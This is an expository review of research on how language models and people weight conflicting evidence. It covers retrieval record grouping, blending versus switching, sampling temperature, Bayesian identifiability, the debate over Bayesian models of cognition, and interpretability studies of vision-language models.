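A system that retrieves documents can change how much weight a language model gives them by dividing the same text into a different number of records. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) took 160 words from a single document that supported one answer and presented them to four small open models as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability the models gave that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the 160 words came from four separate documents, merging them into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

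Extra records also bring extra headers and labels. In a control for this, every prompt had six records, some of them empty, and the same total length. Spreading the words over four records instead of one still raised the probability in all 16 comparisons, 12 of them clearly, but by only 0.6 to 13 points. The headers and labels may therefore explain much of the original effect.

By Bara's theorem, these shifts aren't necessarily errors when the prompt omits the records' origin, because an observer may reasonably take four records as a hint of four sources. In practice, though, developers usually split documents for technical reasons, without meaning to change the weight of the evidence. Showing four copies of one document moved the probabilities by 9 to 52 points across six models, in some cases more than splitting did.

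Liu and colleagues also wrote fictional product campaigns, each made up of four different kinds of text restating one marketing brief. Using the same six-record layout, they found that splitting these texts into four records raised the probability of the campaign's answer by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. The order of the material mattered even more. When the four texts came from independent sources, keeping them in separate records instead of merging them raised the probability by 41 points in Qwen3-8B with one order and lowered it by 50 with the reverse order. These large, opposite effects average to a drop of only 4 points.

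## What measured weights cannot show

A measured weight is an average, so models that handle evidence in quite different ways can have the same weight. Better experiments can distinguish many of these models, but some questions require looking inside them.

### Blending and switching

Suppose again that thermometer A reads 20 degrees with a standard error of 2, thermometer B reads 26 with a standard error of 4, and a model gives A a weight of 0.6. The model might answer 22.4 every time, or it might answer 20 on 60 per cent of trials and 26 on the rest, which also averages 22.4.

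Let w be the probability of following A, and Δ the difference between the sources. An answer that follows A lies (1 − w)Δ from the average, and one that follows B lies wΔ from it. Switching therefore adds

w(1 − w)²Δ² + (1 − w)w²Δ² = w(1 − w)Δ²

to the variance of the answers. Here that is 0.24 × 36 = 8.64, a standard deviation of 2.9 degrees, while the blended answers don't vary at all. Switching also makes the answers less accurate. With these standard errors, the squared difference between the readings averages 4 + 16 = 20, so switching adds 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 to the blending model's error variance of 4.0 and more than doubles it.

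When the readings are typed numbers, a histogram of the answers is enough to distinguish a model that switches between cues from one that blends them. This is harder when the cues are noisy, such as blurred pictures. Suppose the answers to each cue alone have a standard deviation of σ and the switching model follows each cue half the time. Its two groups of answers merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2σ apart, and the conflicts recommended for perception experiments are only 1.4σ to 2.1σ. The variance is a better test. At a conflict of 2.1σ, it is 2.1σ² for the switching model and 0.5σ² for the blending one, and it grows with the size of the conflict only for the switching model.

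Researchers can also fit models of switching directly. *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements*, a study of counting flashes and beeps, includes a model in which the distribution of answers is a weighted sum of the distributions for sight and hearing. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* adds a switching probability for each participant to a model of integration. The fitted probabilities averaged about 0.2 in both of its datasets, which suggests that people mostly blended the cues.

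A language model may switch between A and B across questions, following A every time in one scenario and B every time in the next. Repeating each prompt would then reveal no variation, so the experimenter should calculate a weight from each answer separately and plot all of them. Blending produces a cluster near 0.6, while switching produces clusters at 0 and 1. Individual answers also revealed the copying of interval midpoints in the ruler experiment.

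Yes-or-no answers are harder to interpret, because a model that says yes 75 per cent of the time may be 75 per cent sure or may follow one source three times out of four. Testing the model with sources that agree can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model with no initial preference says yes 90 per cent of the time when given only source A and 60 per cent of the time when given only source B. When given both, a model that follows one source at a time will say yes between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, but one that adds their log-odds will say yes 93 per cent of the time.

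Without single-cue trials, switching between cues can look like integrating them. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, in which people used features of words as cues for choosing which to study again, argues that people who integrate features should choose words with two favoured features more often than words with one. But people who follow one feature at a time should do so too, because a word with both features suits them whichever one they follow.

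### Scatter from the sampling settings

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it picks unlikely words more often. For one-word answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds between two answers by T.

Sampling temperature can make a wrong weight look right. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time should shift the log-odds by 2.20. If it shifts a model's own log-odds by only 1.54, the model is giving it a weight of 0.7. But at a temperature of 0.7, the log-odds calculated from the model's sampled answers shift by 1.54/0.7 = 2.20, so the model looks ideal. Comparing the model's combined-cue answers with its own single-cue answers avoids the problem, because the temperature affects both in the same way.

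When a model's numerical answers follow a bell curve, sampling at temperature T multiplies their variance by T. This doesn't change the ratio of two variances, so the inverse-variance weights stay the same. A bigger problem is that scatter may have little to do with error. A model that answers 0.5 for every picture of a ruler has no scatter, even though its answers don't depend on the pictures. BayesBench, the benchmark in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and one of its two ideal rules calculates weights from the scatter of those answers. That rule would give full weight to such a model's picture answers. Experimenters should calculate reliability from errors and repeat some trials at other temperatures.

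Studies of people face a similar problem when noise enters after sensory processing. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* models this late noise separately and notes that many earlier reports of wrongly weighted cues could not distinguish a bad strategy from imprecise calculation. An experimenter can remove the sampling noise from an open language model by reading the token probabilities directly.

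But those probabilities don't always match what the model writes. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave ten vision-language models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. In the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, the pictured colour scored higher than the usual colour as the next token for only 58 per cent of the pictures. Yet in a later test on part of the same collection, the model's accuracy before any intervention was 83.6 per cent.

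In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the pictured colour ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens, probably because the model was about to write some other word first. Comparing its probability with that of the usual colour therefore revealed little about the eventual answer. Researchers who use token probabilities should also score a sample of written answers.

### One answer, several ideal observers

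A model that answers 22.4 in the greenhouse example departs from the ideal answer of 21.2, but that answer is ideal only under certain assumptions. The table shows three observers whose own assumptions make 22.4 the right answer, and what each would answer if both thermometers read 30.

| Observer's assumption | Readings of 20 and 26 | Readings of 30 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| B's standard error is 2.4, not 4 | 22.4 | 30.0 |
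| Greenhouses are usually about 25 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.6 | 22.4 | 28.4 |
| Guessing too low costs three times as much as guessing too high by the same amount | 22.4 | 31.2 |

The first observer makes a different assumption about noise than the original ideal, the second has a different prior, and the third has a different loss function (the penalty for each error). Researchers can tell them apart with a trial that has no conflict, but not with a single conflict trial.

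Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, work out when this is possible in general. They consider people who estimate a quantity, such as the tilt of a line, and whose loss is the size of the error raised to some power p. Behaviour reveals how precisely a person registers each value. But if the noise is small and the same on every trial, the prior and the loss function can compensate for each other. A person with a prior π₁ and a power p₁ gives the same answers as one with a power p₂ and the prior

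π₂(θ) ∝ π₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J(θ) is the precision with which the person registers the value θ.

Suppose people's perception of vertical lines has half the standard deviation of their perception of slanted ones, so that J is four times as large for vertical lines. A person who penalizes squared errors and expects every tilt equally often would then give answers indistinguishable from those of a person who penalizes absolute errors and considers vertical lines 0.71 times as likely as slanted ones.

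Varying the noise usually solves the problem, because different combinations of prior and loss predict different changes in the answers. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials did. They found the same benefit in data from people who judged the tilt of lines shown for different lengths of time. With 2,000 judgements at one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5, but the difference could exceed 20 when the same number of judgements was spread over two exposure times.

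One exception matters for estimates of length and duration. If noise grows in proportion to the quantity, and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, testing extra noise levels doesn't separate the prior from the loss function, but changing which values people see can. BayesBench includes logarithmic versions of its fitted observers, so this limit may apply to inferring a model's prior and loss function from them.

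### The argument over Bayesian models of the mind

In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, partly because data constrain it so little. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on their article, sketches a proof that any behaviour counts as rational if the theorist may choose the prior, the likelihood and the utilities freely. The following year Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that theorists use this freedom in practice. They wrote that if the data had come out differently, theorists would have built another Bayesian model and still concluded that people are nearly optimal.

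The tilt aftereffect shows how this could happen. After someone looks at a tilted line for a while, a vertical line seems to tilt the other way. A prior based on recent experience should instead pull the judgement towards the earlier line's tilt. Some Bayesian theorists therefore attribute the effect to a change in how the visual system encodes lines. They may be right, but a theory that can explain a shift in either direction is hard to refute unless researchers measure the prior or the encoding separately.

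Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesian theorists rarely compare their models with theories in which people use rules of thumb that work reasonably well. The two often make similar predictions, since both assume that people are good at the task.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that a particular Bayesian model can fail a test even if the general approach can't, and that the same is true of neural-network theories of the mind. They argued that Bayesian models only seem more flexible because their assumptions are explicit. They cited one study that measured the relevant distributions before predicting people's answers, and another that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives. They said their aim is to explain behaviour, with optimality as a tool. Bowers and Davis answered that it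 isn't always clear what the explanation adds to the statement that people perform nearly optimally. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, denied that anyone held the view Jones and Love had attacked.

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, found departures from the standard ideal in all eight areas of research they reviewed. In cue combination, some people gave cues the wrong weights, and others did no better with two cues than with one. Rahnev and Denison suspected that researchers usually hope to find optimal behaviour and so underreport such results. They wanted to drop the question of whether people are optimal, because the answer depends on the assumptions. For example, someone who seems careless may be saving time or effort. They wanted researchers to specify an observer's noise, prior, costs and decision rule, and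 to test all four equally. Stocker, in *Credo for optimality*, agreed that the label "optimal" doesn't help in comparing models, but argued that searching for optimal behaviour had been valuable in deriving them.

The critics' objection is weaker against a language-model experiment whose prompt specifies the noise, the prior and the penalty for errors. It is stronger when researchers explain a surprising result afterwards by supposing that the model treated the prompt as unreliable. They can guard against this by setting their assumptions before they see the answers, fitting rival rules to the same data, and checking whether that explanation predicts answers in new conditions.

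### Matching the ideal weights

Weights and precision that match the ideal predictions don't prove that an observer combines cues. If one cue is much more reliable than the other, ideal combination is barely more precise than using the better cue alone, as Scarfe showed for most of Ernst and Banks's noise levels. The table gives the gain in precision and the number of trials needed per condition to detect it at two standard errors, assuming independent Gaussian errors.

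| Standard deviation of the worse cue relative to the better | Reduction in standard deviation from ideal combination | Trials needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | about 35 |
| 2 | 11% | about 320 |
| 3 | 5% | about 1,440 |

*Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* simulates 18 people who never combine cues. Each follows whichever cue is better for them, and the worse cue is three times as noisy. The first cue is better for five of them and the second for the other 13. The group performs significantly better with both cues than with the second cue alone (p = 0.003), so it seems to benefit from having both. The difference is not significant when each person's performance with both cues is compared with their performance with their own better cue (p = 0.388).

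The simulated group's precision with both cues also did not differ significantly from the ideal prediction, so a researcher who tested only for departures from that prediction could have concluded that these people were ideal integrators. The comparison that can create a false benefit did so every time in the worst simulated conditions. The researchers also screened 45 real studies published between 2002 and 2022, and 80 per cent of them used this comparison.

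Averages across people can also hide individual biases. In experiments where people choose between two similar stimuli, the group often shows little bias. But when Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who each completed four sessions, they found a significant bias in 57 of the 68 sessions. A set of language models could likewise look ideal on average if some relied too much on text and others too much on images.

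Among the language-model experiments, BayesBench comes closest to testing for a gain in precision. Llama-4 Maverick did better with both text and images than with either alone, and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, though only on two of the three tasks. But a model could also achieve this gain by picking the better cue for each item, so the gain doesn't prove that the models blend cues. The benchmark's summary charts use 68 per cent intervals, which are too narrow to rule out chance for small differences. Language models can answer thousands of items, so researchers could test for gains that would be impractical to measure in people.

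### Calculation and judgement

People in perception experiments can't calculate the ideal weights because they don't know the error variances of their own senses. A model can calculate them if the prompt states the accuracy of every source, which makes the task a statistics exercise. The best reasoning models solved such exercises almost perfectly when the prompt included how several reports shared an origin.

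In people, skill at such exercises and skill at combining cues don't go together. Bowers and Davis describe a blood test that detects 99.5 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 200 has cancer, the probability that someone who tests positive has it is

0.005 × 0.995 / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) = 0.33

In one study, only 22 per cent of general practitioners could solve a problem of this kind, although doctors presumably combine sight and touch as well as anyone else. Conversely, a language model could be excellent at arithmetic but poor at judging whether to believe a blurred receipt or an email.

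BayesBench switched reasoning off where possible. This removes written working, but many people don't use models this way, and it can't rule out calculation inside the network.

A more informative test would present the same sources twice, once with their accuracies stated and once with only their past reports and the true answers. A model that weights the sources correctly only when their accuracies are stated can apply the formula but may not be able to judge reliability for itself.

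Experimenters can also include figures that a sensible reader would question. Suppose the thermometers read 20 and 40 degrees, with the same standard errors of 2 and 4. The formula gives 24 degrees, but readings this far apart should almost never occur if the standard errors are right. A model with good judgement would treat one thermometer as probably broken.

None of this makes calculation a fault. If a user supplies accurate figures, calculating is exactly what the model should do.

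### Wording and staged conflicts

A weight measured with one wording may not hold for another. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked three models about the colour of recoloured objects in eight ways, using 100 pictures per model. In 82 per cent of cases, the model favoured the same colour with all eight wordings. Answers about size were less stable, with agreement falling to between 48 and 54 per cent when the question changed from which of two objects was bigger to which was smaller. The researchers suspect that the models were partly reacting to keywords. Experimenters should therefore estimate the weight separately for each wording and report how much it varies.

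A language model can easily detect a conflict between sources, and this may also affect its answer. If one document gives 20 and another 26, the model might infer that one figure is a typing error, that someone has edited the picture, or that it is taking a test. If 26 is a typing error, the model should ignore it. If the task looks like an exercise in averaging, the model may average the figures even where it would normally discount one of them. *Learning new perceptual skills* raises a similar possibility for people, who may follow only one cue once they notice a large conflict.

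None of the cue-combination experiments on language models appears to have checked whether models take the conflicts for tests, or whether they weight the sources differently when they do, so for now this is only a possible explanation of an odd result. Experimenters could ask the model, after it has answered, why the sources disagree. They could also compare answers whose written reasoning mentions an error or a test with answers whose reasoning doesn't. Neither method is conclusive, because a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its answer.

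Natural conflicts would provide a better comparison. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest using unusual real-world colours instead of edited ones. For instance, an unaltered photograph of a naturally blue lobster conflicts with what a model has learned about lobsters' colour. Researchers can't control the size of natural conflicts as precisely as edited ones, so they would need both kinds.

### From behaviour to mechanism

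Two models can give the same weights to conflicting evidence through different internal processes. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to bird flight, where aerodynamics explains what a wing has to do but not how muscle and bone do it. Researchers have to examine and alter a model's internal activity to find out how it settles a conflict.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether models that call a blue banana yellow have failed to register the blue. They trained simple classifiers to recognize the pictured colour from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked well from the early layers onwards, and almost equally well whether or not the model answered correctly. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answer a model would give. Much of the failure therefore seems to occur after the model has registered the colour, when it uses that information to answer.

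To test for causes, the researchers took the internal activity from a run with a yellow banana and inserted it into a run with the blue one. Replacing the activity at every position in one layer changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. This is unsurprising, since the later layers then received only the yellow banana's activity. Replacing only the image positions was more informative. It had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text positions had almost none, so the colour was still stored mainly with the image at that depth.

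In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the picture the same and changed the question. They showed five models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models were right about the pictured colour at least 86 per cent of the time. They were right about the usual colour more than 91 per cent of the time with a normal picture, but only 18 to 56 per cent of the time with a recoloured one.

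The researchers then looked for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text and image, that affected the choice. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of the heads had a strong effect. Switching off the heads that favoured stored knowledge changed 68 to 96 per cent of answers about the usual colour to the pictured one, but changed at most 7.5 per cent of answers about the picture. The models therefore seem to answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. The tests used only pictures for which a model had originally answered both questions correctly, which excluded most of the recoloured pictures for some models.

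Similar behaviour had different internal causes. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, some attention heads shifted their attention between the image and the text, depending on the question. In PaliGemma, the information at the positions the heads attended to changed instead. A behavioural weight would not reveal this difference, which would matter to a developer trying to correct the model by changing its attention.

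These experiments don't yet explain how a model adjusts its weights to reliability, because neither varied how clear the pictures were. Researchers could test this with Barua and colleagues' grid of blurred images and scrambled passages. They could switch off a group of heads, repeat the single-cue and two-cue trials, and estimate the weights again. If only the weights changed and the single-cue evidence stayed the same, those heads would be involved in combining the cues. If the single-cue evidence changed too, the heads would also be involved in reading each cue.
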